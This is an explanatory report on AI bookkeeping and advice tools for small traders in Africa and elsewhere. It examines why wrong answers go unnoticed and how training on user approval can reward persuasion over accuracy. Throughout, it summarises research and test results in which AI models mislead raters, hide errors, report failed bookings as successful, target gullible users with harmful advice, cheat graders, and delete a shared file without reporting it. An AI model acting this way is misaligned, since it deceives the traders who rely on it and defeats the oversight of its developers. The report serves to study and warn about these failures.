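# Misaligned AI tools for small traders who cannot easily check the answers

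## Small traders, the AI tools they use and what checking an answer takes

Small traders in low- and middle-income countries increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) tools on their phones to keep accounts, plan stock, set prices and answer customers. Some of the tools' answers are wrong, and a wrong figure for last week's profit looks much like a right one. Whether a trader can spot the error depends on how the tool went wrong and what the trader can check the answer against.

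Fortune Anyalebechi sells plates, spoons and gas cylinders at Creek Road Market in Port Harcourt, Nigeria. He records each sale by typing it into a WhatsApp chat with Cha, the AI assistant in a bookkeeping app called Invoicer. Cha sends back its interpretation of the sale, and when Anyalebechi answers yes, the sale goes into his records. According to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *Port city's ambitious startup scene spawns AI business app* (2026), he once let a customer take goods on credit without writing it down or taking her number, and was never paid. More recently, a buyer paid part of her bill and promised the rest within two weeks. Anyalebechi gave Cha the details, the app sent him reminders up to the due date, and he followed up with the buyer and was paid.

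The confirmation step addresses an early problem. In the early days, Invoicer's founder Victor Agbenro said, Cha sometimes acted on unclear messages and wrote mistakes into merchants' records, and one wrong entry can throw off every total after it. Asking for a yes works because Anyalebechi was there when the sale happened and knows whether it was six plates or sixteen. But if he asks Cha what his profit was this week or which product is selling fastest, he has much less to compare the answer with. He said that before the app, he couldn't really tell his monthly profit at all.

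### Who small traders are and what they ask for

A small trader is the owner of a very small, usually informal business, such as a market stall or kiosk, with few or no employees. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, counts an activity as informal when it is "not covered or insufficiently covered by formal arrangements", in law or in practice. *DAIEM* (Rahman, Haque and Sultana, 2024) uses that definition in its study of people who buy and sell through Facebook in Bangladesh.

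Kenya had 7.4 million micro, small and medium firms in 2016, and women owned about 55% of them, according to Mehmood (2024). Nigeria has an estimated 40 million, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis. Both counts include firms much larger than a market stall, though about 96% of the Nigerian firms are micro businesses.

Owners mostly want AI tools for everyday business tasks. *Adopted, not embedded* (Malik, Naz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,072 women entrepreneurs in low- and middle-income countries. Among the frequent AI users, 66% used it for marketing, 40% for bookkeeping and finance, and 33% for operations. The report explains that owners start where experiments are easy and mistakes cost little. A bad stock order can cost a week's income, far more than a clumsy advertisement.

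Some owners give the software a bigger role than that. The Bangladeshi sellers whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed described the platform's algorithm as a kind of team member that handled sales and marketing. Buyers in the same study trusted dealing with people more, and a seller who has handed customer chats over to the software may be slow to notice this.

### Services running in 2025 and 2026

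Most of these tools run inside WhatsApp because many traders already sell there. Whitehead (2026), in *Meta's New AI Business Tools Skip WhatsApp*, reports that 93% of Meta's AI prompts in Africa come through the app. ICTworks describes a Kenyan trial of a GPT-4 business mentor that also reached its users through WhatsApp.

SABY, the ILO's own adviser, is a WhatsApp chatbot built on the agency's Start and Improve Your Business course. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives the ILO's figures for the pilot, which centres on Kenya. By July 2026, 838 entrepreneurs had used it and exchanged more than 64,000 messages, about 76 each. They asked about stock records, staffing and whether to grow. These users are engaged, but they are few compared with the over 15 million people who, according to Mehmood, have been trained through the course.

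SABY runs on software from MAIA, a coaching service for small businesses and farmers with users in Peru, Panama and Colombia. MAIA's *AI business coaching* lists more than 13,600 entrepreneurs "reached" and 3,547 who sent a message in May 2026, so about a quarter of those reached were active that month. Other services tend to publish only the number reached, and their monthly active users are probably also well below it.

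In Nigeria, payment assistants have the larger user counts. Xara lets a user send money, issue invoices, track profit and loss and calculate tax by chat. *Xara is Turning WhatsApp into a Financial Command Center for Nigerian Businesses* (Aladenola, 2026) reports that it had over 52,000 users by June 2026. Xara began as a personal finance assistant and added business accounts later, so the number of traders among those users could be far smaller. Azza, a rival that accepts typed messages, voice notes and photographs of payment slips, has over 13,800 registered users in eight countries. *Now you can pay with Whatsapp, thanks to this Nigerian* (AfricaNewsAnalysis, 2026) reports that many of them run small informal businesses from their own phones.

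Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is the big provider of AI tools for customer messages. Meta (2026) announced in June that more than one million businesses use its Business Agent to answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. The figure covers firms of every size, and Meta does not give a separate number for stallholders. The agent can recommend products, book appointments and close sales. It is free at first, and Meta plans to introduce paid subscriptions later.

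A trader without a smartphone has fewer choices. One is Maggi Mami, a voice adviser that Nestlé is piloting for the women who sell food ingredients in the open markets of West and Central Africa. They call a toll-free number from any basic phone and ask questions in a local language. The advice covers pricing, stock, portion control and cash flow, and draws on the experience of established traders, according to *MAGGI unveils MAGGI MAMI, an AI-powered initiative* (2026), a release from Nestlé's technology partner, Viamo. The pilot started in Côte d'Ivoire.

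For several other tools in this field, the sources describe plans more than use. FarmerAI, a chatbot for Kenyan potato farmers, had a target of 800 to 1,000 enrolments in 2025, which Developing Telecoms reported at its launch, but this target doesn't show how many farmers used it. In South Africa, the payments company Yoco announced an AI agent for small firms in June 2026. *Yoco Unveils AI Business Agent and 20-Plus New Tools* (Whitehead, 2026) described it as something businesses "could soon have". Knowlix, a Munich company, launched in the same month with support for 29 African countries but no customers in any of them (Kareem, 2026, *Knowlix AI launches business platform across 29 African markets*).

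Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many small traders use AI. In the best survey, by Malik and colleagues, 82% of the women used AI tools in their businesses and a further 14% planned to. But the report describes its respondents as digitally connected, so they were unlikely to include a woman selling stock cubes with a basic phone. The 82% is a fair guide to owners who already do much of their business online. The share among market stallholders in general is almost certainly lower, possibly much lower.

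### Plain errors, degraded outputs and gamed outputs

A tool can fail a trader in quite different ways. Imagine a vegetable stall whose owner keeps the books by chat.

If the owner types "3K" for a sack of onions, meaning 3,000 shillings, and the tool enters 3, that is a plain error. Nothing in the tool's design favours this mistake, and the next one may make a figure too high instead of too low. Developers can reduce these errors. For example, in Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian tech founder built bookkeeping tool*, the founder of Ghost Ledger, another Nigerian WhatsApp bookkeeping tool, says it accepts market shorthand like "3K". Plain errors also tend to be easy to notice, because a sack of onions costs far more than 3 shillings.

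Next the owner asks, in Swahili, how to keep tomatoes from spoiling, and gets two vague sentences. The same question in English would have produced advice on sorting, shade and how many days the tomatoes should last. The Swahili answer is a degraded output, meaning one of lower quality than other users get, or than the tool could give, with no visible sign that it is worse. Weaker performance in local languages is one cause. Both sentences may be true, so the owner would have to see the English answer to notice the problem.

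At closing time, the cash box holds 400 shillings less than the books say it should. The owner asks the tool to sort out the difference, and the tool makes the totals agree by adding a 400-shilling transport expense that nobody paid. This is a gamed output, one that passes the check without doing the task properly. The shortfall might have come from theft, or from a credit sale that nobody wrote down. Anyalebechi used to add up his notebook each evening and compare it with his cash and his bank balance. When they didn't match, he at least knew that something was wrong, but an invented expense removes that warning.

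Ordinary training can produce gamed outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly, and raters can reward only what they can see. A tool is misaligned if its behaviour serves something other than the user's interest, such as approval, engagement or the provider's revenue. Revenue is a particular concern when a supplier provides the advice. Food Business MEA's *Nestlé launches AI tool Maggi Mami to support women traders* reports that the market women for whom Nestlé built the tool account for over 70% of Maggi's sales in the region. Nestlé therefore has a stake in what they stock. This isn't evidence that the advice favours Maggi cubes, but a trader would have a hard time checking whether it does.

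All of these failures can cost the owner the same 400 shillings, but they require different checks. A quick look catches a fair share of plain errors. It will not catch gamed output that was shaped to pass a quick look, however often the owner repeats it. It also misses degraded output, which shows nothing obviously wrong.

### What checking takes

Verification capacity is the time, skill and independent sources a user has for finding out whether an output is right.

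Time is the main concern for most traders. Ghost Ledger's founder said market traders still keep paper records because they lack the time for complicated accounting software, even though they have smartphones and WhatsApp. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 69% of respondents named time savings as a benefit of AI, while 18% named cost savings. Checking an answer uses some of the time the tool saved. Tsipursky imagines a Nairobi tailor who saves 30 minutes on each batch of quotations, then loses most of that gain through one mistake in the quantity of fabric.

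Skill means literacy and numeracy, which vary widely among traders. The same founder said that record-keeping is "not a literacy problem". Yet Nestlé runs a literacy programme that has supported over 2,500 women traders in Abidjan, many of whom have never been to school, according to Future Media News' *In Côte d'Ivoire women traders are defying expectations with Nestlé* (2025). In the Bangladeshi study, by contrast, every participant had at least a higher secondary education. These accounts can all be right, since they describe different people. Voice tools let someone who can't read ask a question, but they help less with checking the answer, because a spoken answer is gone when the call ends. Numeracy is a separate problem, since an owner may read every word of a profit statement and still not notice that it leaves out the rent.

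The last part of checking an answer is having something else to compare it with, such as a notebook, a cash count, a bank balance, the woman at the next stall, a supplier or an accountant. The second source has to be one that could differ from the app, as a cash count can. Asking the same assistant again is a much weaker test, as it may repeat the mistake. Adopting a tool can also lead a trader to stop keeping a notebook. Agbenro is right that a trader who loses the book loses everything in it, but a trader who stops keeping one loses a record made independently of the app.

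The second source is often a person. In a 2021 World Bank survey cited by AfricaNewsAnalysis, a third of African mobile money users could not use the app without help from a relative, friend or agent. Such helpers are a familiar subject in research on information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D). These helpers may know no more about stock forecasts than the trader does.

The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a user takes to be right, shows how well all this works in practice. If a tool gives an owner ten wrong answers in a month and the owner believes seven, the rate is 70%. Accepting an answer unchecked is often sensible, since some errors are less trouble than the check. It becomes overreliance when the user would have done better to check or ignore the answer than to act on it. Failure detection is noticing, before or after acting, that a tool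 or a seller has failed the user.

### When an owner can judge the answer

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality, and the classification carries over well to AI outputs. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated goods a buyer can judge by inspecting them before purchase, such as a dress, from goods a buyer can judge only by using them, such as tinned tuna. These are usually called search goods and experience goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, and so has to trust the surgeon that the operation was needed.

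When an AI tool drafts a reply to a customer in a language the owner reads well, the owner can do most of the checking by reading it before sending it. That makes the reply close to a search good, meaning one whose quality a buyer can judge before buying. If the reply is translated into a language the owner doesn't read, the owner can no longer check it this way.

Advice on how much to stock is more like an experience good. If the tool recommends forty kilos of tomatoes, the owner knows by Saturday whether they sold or went soft. But overstocking is easier to notice than understocking, because the owner sees the rotten tomatoes but, if the stall sells out by noon, sees few of the customers who would have come later.

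Pricing advice is close to a credence good, one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. An owner who raises a price from 50 shillings to 55 sees the week's sales at 55 but can't see what they would have been at 50. MAIA publishes a sample coaching exchange in which Rosa, who sells meals in Peru, has raised her menu prices. She reports that almost nobody complained and that she sold the same as always, and the coach congratulates her on about 120 soles more a month. That figure depends entirely on her sales having stayed the same, and the normal ups and downs of a week could easily hide the loss of a few regulars.

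A weekly profit figure is a credence good for many owners, but anyone with the receipts, a free evening and good arithmetic could recalculate it. Darby and Karni define credence goods by how hard it is to get the extra information needed to judge them. The same output can therefore be a credence good for one trader and easy for another to check, depending on each trader's capacity to verify it.

### An example stall

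Suppose a stall sells 20,000 shillings of goods a week and earns its owner 3,000 shillings in profit on average, a margin of 15%. These figures are invented for illustration. The profit varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1,500 shillings. If the variation follows a normal distribution, profit falls below 1,500 shillings in about one week in six and rises above 4,500 about as often, even if the owner runs the stall equally well every week.

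The owner works 60 hours a week and makes 50 shillings an hour on average, so a ten-minute check costs a little over 8 shillings. If the owner asked an assistant ten questions a day, six days a week, and spent ten minutes checking each answer, the checks would take ten hours a week, worth 500 shillings or a sixth of the profit. The actual cost depends on when the owner checks, since ten minutes can mean several lost sales in the morning rush but may cost nothing on a quiet afternoon.

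## How training for approval can produce answers that only look right

An owner who skips the ten-minute check may still tap the thumbs-up under an answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note that OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train its models on such ratings. A thumbs-up on an unchecked answer can therefore influence how a later model answers everyone.

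### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF begins with a model that already writes fluently. The developer has it answer many questions, often twice each, and pays people to pick the better answer. Those choices train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a new answer. The original model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop can run through thousands of answers without a person reading any of them.

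Developers usually assume that a rater choosing between two answers, worth G₁ and G₂ to the rater, picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better answer. The rater picks each of two equally good answers half the time. With β at 1, the rater picks an answer worth one unit more about 73% of the time. Given enough choices, developers can work backwards from these percentages to find the difference in worth between any two answers. But if the rater doesn't see everything that matters, the same calculation gives the difference in how good the answers looked.

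Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Suppose a tool reports a weekly profit of 3,400 shillings when the true figure is 2,600, because it left out the rent. A rater with three minutes sees a tidy table whose columns add up, and approves it. A reward model trained on thousands of similar approvals gives tidy tables high scores. Training then pushes the tool towards tidy tables, but towards including the rent only if raters notice when it is missing.

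Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the score without doing the task properly. Gamed outputs are the result.

### When persuasion pays better than accuracy

How strongly training favours persuasion depends on how often raters catch mistakes. A simple model, for illustration only, makes this clearer. Suppose a tool gives the right answer a share *a* of the time and users approve every right answer. They also approve a share *f* of the wrong ones, which is the false acceptance rate. Total approval is then:

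*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose a share *a* of a tool's answers are right, and users approve all of these and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Raising accuracy by one percentage point then raises approval by only 1 − *f* points, because users would have approved some of the corrected answers anyway. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that *f* rises by one point, raises approval by 1 − *a* points. Whenever *f* is greater than *a*, the one-point rise in *f* therefore increases approval more than the one-point rise in accuracy.

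For a tool that is right 80% of the time, the numbers look like this:

| | Careful users (*f* = 0.2) | Users who can rarely check (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 84% | 98% |
| Gain from one more point of accuracy | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Gain from one more point of persuasiveness | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Accuracy raises approval four times as much as persuasion does when users are careful, but only half as much when they can rarely check the answers. The tool also gets its best ratings from the people least able to catch its mistakes, so a provider that looks only at satisfaction scores would think it was serving them especially well.

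A point of persuasiveness is probably easier to gain than a point of accuracy, although the two are equally hard in the model. A better stock forecast may need sales data that the tool doesn't have, while a confident tone needs no data. If persuasiveness were more than four times easier to improve, improving it would earn more approval for the same effort, even from careful users.

Users also reject some right answers, such as a correct profit figure that is lower than they hoped. If they reject a share *r* of right answers, a point of persuasiveness adds more approval than a point of accuracy once *f* exceeds *a* − *r*, a lower threshold than *a*. But the incentive to persuade shrinks as tools become more accurate. At 95% accuracy, even with *f* at 0.9, a point of accuracy adds 0.1 points of approval and a point of persuasiveness adds only 0.05.

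The most important assumption is about whose feedback trains the model. If careful paid raters supply all of it, training favours accuracy, which benefits even traders who never check anything. In a mixed pool, the outcome depends on the average false acceptance rate. Traders with *f* at 0.9 would have to supply more than six-sevenths of the ratings before training favoured persuasion overall. But that calculation assumes the tool behaves the same way with everyone. If it can detect which users rarely check, training can make it accurate with careful users and persuasive with the rest, however few of them there are.

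### A test with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, it wrote short programs. For the story task, the team tried one reward model trained on ratings of arguments from the same kind of task and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they noticed that raters usually tried only two or three easy inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

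They then hired 35 native English speakers to judge the story answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each story answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the raters wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed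 the first one.

After going through the code, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that flaws in the set-up may explain much of this. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of examples, the model didn't have the information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In terms of the approval model, accuracy was almost impossible to improve, so persuasion was the only way left to earn a higher score.

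Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with the full story available to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. After the original training, it had been about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. The reward rose along with accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

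Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because human raters often can't read a long source either. That is true of many raters, but the original paper didn't mention it, and readers would have assumed the set-up was ordinary RLHF. The critics attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking didn't return. The older model or the way it was prompted probably played a part too, but the critics didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

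The critique covers less than the original study, because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the task-specific or programming settings or repeat the human study. They did find that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems. The raters did accept more wrong answers after the training, so the study remains good evidence that people can miss errors when a model has learned to sound right. It is much weaker evidence that well-run RLHF produces such a model, and the size of the effect shouldn't be applied to commercial tools.

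Even so, a small trader's tool can really be in the position the critics describe as a bug. If an owner records only half the day's sales and then asks for the profit, neither the tool nor someone rating its answer from the chat alone has the information to work out the correct figure.

### Training on users' own ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' own ratings. In the best-known example, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training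 that limited flattery. A sycophantic model would be a problem for a stallholder who has already decided to raise prices and asks whether it's a good idea.

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced far worse behaviour in simulations, which they describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

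In one simulation, the user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking fails with an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it mostly stopped doing so during training. Instead, it told users that the booking had gone through, asked for more details as though nothing had happened, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

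The bookkeeping and payment assistants that traders use in WhatsApp could fail in the same way. Cha's confirmation step lets Fortune Anyalebechi check how the app understood a sale, but the app saves the sale only after that check. If the save failed and the assistant still reported success, nothing in the chat would look wrong. There is no evidence that Cha does this. The risk would be greater if a developer trained such a tool on users' ratings of the chat.

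In another simulation, users talked to the assistant about personal problems, including drug use. Williams and colleagues made a small share of these users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and gave them background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

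The six-sevenths threshold gives no protection here, because the model can tell the groups apart. The model didn't need an explicit statement that the user was gullible. A trader's messages also contain possible clues, such as the language, the spelling and whether the trader ever questions an answer. Williams and colleagues didn't test clues like these, so it's unclear how well a model could use them.

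The obvious fixes didn't work well. The team had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking simulation, this stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

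The users were simulated, with rather crude personalities, and the models were small ones from 2024. Williams and colleagues cited Wen's human raters as support for their findings, but that support is weaker now that Carroll and others have criticised the Wen study. The simulations still show that a simple training method can find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

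Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk than ratings from users, who reveal much more about themselves. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on most people but can't target one person's weaknesses.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

Hidden booking errors are an example of a more general problem that Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically. They assume that a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the work accordingly. Standard RLHF then finds the behaviour that looks best to the rater. How good the work looks equals how good it is, plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate:

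apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose training settles on behaviour that looks better to the rater than the best possible behaviour but is actually worse. The rater must then be overestimating its value more, or underestimating it less, than they would for the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for raising the overestimate in order to look better, and "overjustification" for reducing the underestimate at the expense of the work itself. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

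One example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log shows no error, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely gives the clean log a good rating, so the assistant learns to hide errors. In small simulations, the assistant switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

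The same reasoning applies to the vegetable stall whose cash box was 400 shillings short. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the owner values an honestly balanced book at 10 points, an openly reported shortfall at 4, and a shortfall covered by an invented expense at 0. An owner who believes there is a probability *p* that the tool faked a balanced book will value that book at 10(1 − *p*). Faking the balance earns a better rating than reporting the shortfall whenever *p* is below 0.6, so honesty earns the tool a better rating only if the owner is quite suspicious of every balanced book.

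Overjustification is less worrying but can still waste a trader's time. In Lang's example, the assistant produces a long log to prove that it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read it. A bookkeeping tool might explain every sale in ten lines for the same reason.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training process information about what the rater couldn't see. In three of four small test cases, this led to the best behaviour where standard training had failed. But the method requires a good description of what raters believe about the hidden part of the work. A developer in California may have little idea what a stallholder in Mombasa assumes about a bookkeeping app.

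### Cheating in recent models

Much of today's training uses automated graders, such as tests that check whether a program runs, instead of human raters. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training leads models to put what the grader rewards ahead of what users and developers want. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which told one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and told the other the reverse.

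The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So what the model had learned about the grader affected its behavior much more later in training.

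The 9% figure is encouraging because it suggests that a grader known to reward honesty can get mostly honest behaviour. But the tests used unreleased versions without safety training, so the percentages aren't estimates for ChatGPT. Graders also have to recognise an honest answer before they can reward it, which in bookkeeping may require seeing the receipts.

Released models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of 20 models working as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to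 free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
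| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Faisal |

The low rates at the top of the table show that modern training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating. The choice of model makes a big difference, and a trader chatting with an assistant in WhatsApp may not know which model it uses. These rates don't directly measure how often a model would cheat when working on a trader's accounts. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test.

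The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models hacking exercises with clear limits and counted any attempt to go outside them as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. The institute also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules. Asking a bookkeeping tool whether it did the accounts properly is therefore a poor way to check them.

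Weak checks can lead AI agents to cheat even when nobody has set a bad example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of AI agents cheated in the first round after being told that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a trader's books, the only visible test may be whether the total matches the cash box.

People notice some of these failures in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of AI agents misbehaving, with 9.1% labelled as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. Most of the reports describe little or no lasting damage. But they come from places such as GitHub, where programmers discuss code, and include only failures that someone noticed, so a collection like this would miss most of the gamed outputs that fooled a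 market trader.

### Tests of AI bookkeeping

Bookkeeping tests give a better idea of what might go wrong for a trader. AccountingBench, from the New York research team Penrose Labs, had models keep a software company's books for a year and compared the results with a professional accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, later in the year.

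The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others without first working out what they were. When the numbers no longer made sense, the models stopped trying to correct them, and the errors built up from month to month. These look like ordinary mistakes, and they aren't evidence that the models forced the accounts to balance.

A tool should make fewer mistakes with a stall's accounts than with a software company's, because they are far simpler, but a stall has less room for error. If a tool overstated the example stall's weekly sales of 20,000 shillings by 15%, it would add 3,000 shillings to the books, as much as the owner's average profit.

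Models have since improved, at least at sorting transactions into categories. In an earlier test by the accounting software company Digits, described in Public Accountant, no general-purpose model got more than 70% of 17,792 transactions right. Digits' newer *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the leading models did better than outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Digits sells AI bookkeeping, so it has an interest in the result, but an independent panel of accountants set the correct answers.

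DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested AI models in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). The best model, a version of Grok, still got about one task in six wrong. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. The versions may differ, but a model that does well at accounting won't necessarily report its own failures.

AI bookkeeping can work well when a professional reviews it. Public Accountant describes research from Stanford and MIT in which accountants with AI tools finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner without loss of quality. Few stallholders have an accountant to review the tool's work, so they depend more on whether its summary matches its records.

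That match is often poor. FinBalance, a newer test, has models read business documents, write accounting entries and produce a balance sheet. The researchers then rebuild the balance sheet from the model's own entries. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports significant gaps between the two versions. Of these tests, FinBalance is the closest to the invented transport expense at the vegetable stall, because the balance sheet can look fine even though the entries don't support it. The gaps could come from carelessness as easily as from gaming, and an owner who reads only the balance sheet would miss them either way.

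Sometimes a model finds the problem and still doesn't report it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tasks that more than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved. A model might find a discrepancy early in a task, then leave it out of its final entry or contradict what it found. At the vegetable stall, a tool that failed like this would find the missing 400 shillings but give the owner accounts that didn't mention them.

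## Why the same tools can work worse for small traders

The models in the accounting tests worked from written records. A trader may instead record a sale in a voice note, in Swahili with English product names, which the tool has to transcribe before it can do any bookkeeping. If the transcript is wrong, the books will be wrong too, even if the model would never force them to balance.

A trader who doesn't speak English will probably get a worse transcript than an English speaker using the same tool. Limited information about local taxes and prices can also make answers worse, as can the model's assumptions about who is asking and the provider's choices about how to make money.

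### Speech and language

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) measured it on speech that mixes languages, as everyday conversation in much of Africa does. They collected 61 hours of YouTube videos and podcasts, had native speakers transcribe them, and tested five speech recognition systems on 12 languages. The table shows the rates for three of the systems on some of these languages.

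| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 34.1% | 36.4% | 39.0% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 32.8% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| Hausa | 31.8% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| Amharic | 24.6% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Yoruba | 45.5% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| Igbo | 46.9% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Luganda | 43.9% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 35.9% | 55.1% | 56.5% |

Ashungafac and colleagues work at Intron, which makes Sahara, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the three systems perform similarly in Swahili but very differently in Luganda, and a trader in Kampala who picks a tool built on one that handles Luganda badly will find voice notes almost useless.

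Some of these errors are harmless, because the team counted a missing tone mark as an error and a reader can often work out the word without it. But without tone marks, the Yoruba word *igba* can mean "two hundred" or "garden egg", a small aubergine, and a bookkeeping tool would have to guess which meaning was intended. In other ways, the test was easier than use in a market would be, because the team told each system the main language of every clip, and podcasters tend to speak clearly into a good microphone.

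The study gives no separate error rate for numbers or prices, which matter most to a trader. If errors fell evenly across words, Sahara would get every word of a five-word Swahili voice note right only about one time in eight. Errors tend to cluster, so the actual share would be higher. Numbers might be easier to transcribe than other words because they are common, but they might also be harder to recover from context, because nothing else in "sixteen plates" shows that the speaker said "sixty".

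The type of error matters too. In tests on mixed English and Yoruba speech, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that wrong words made up 69% to 73% of the better systems' errors, while extra words made up 46% and 65% of the errors in the two worst audio models. Errors were most common where the speaker switched into Yoruba. In a trader's books, a wrong word could turn one product into another, and an extra word could add something that nobody sold.

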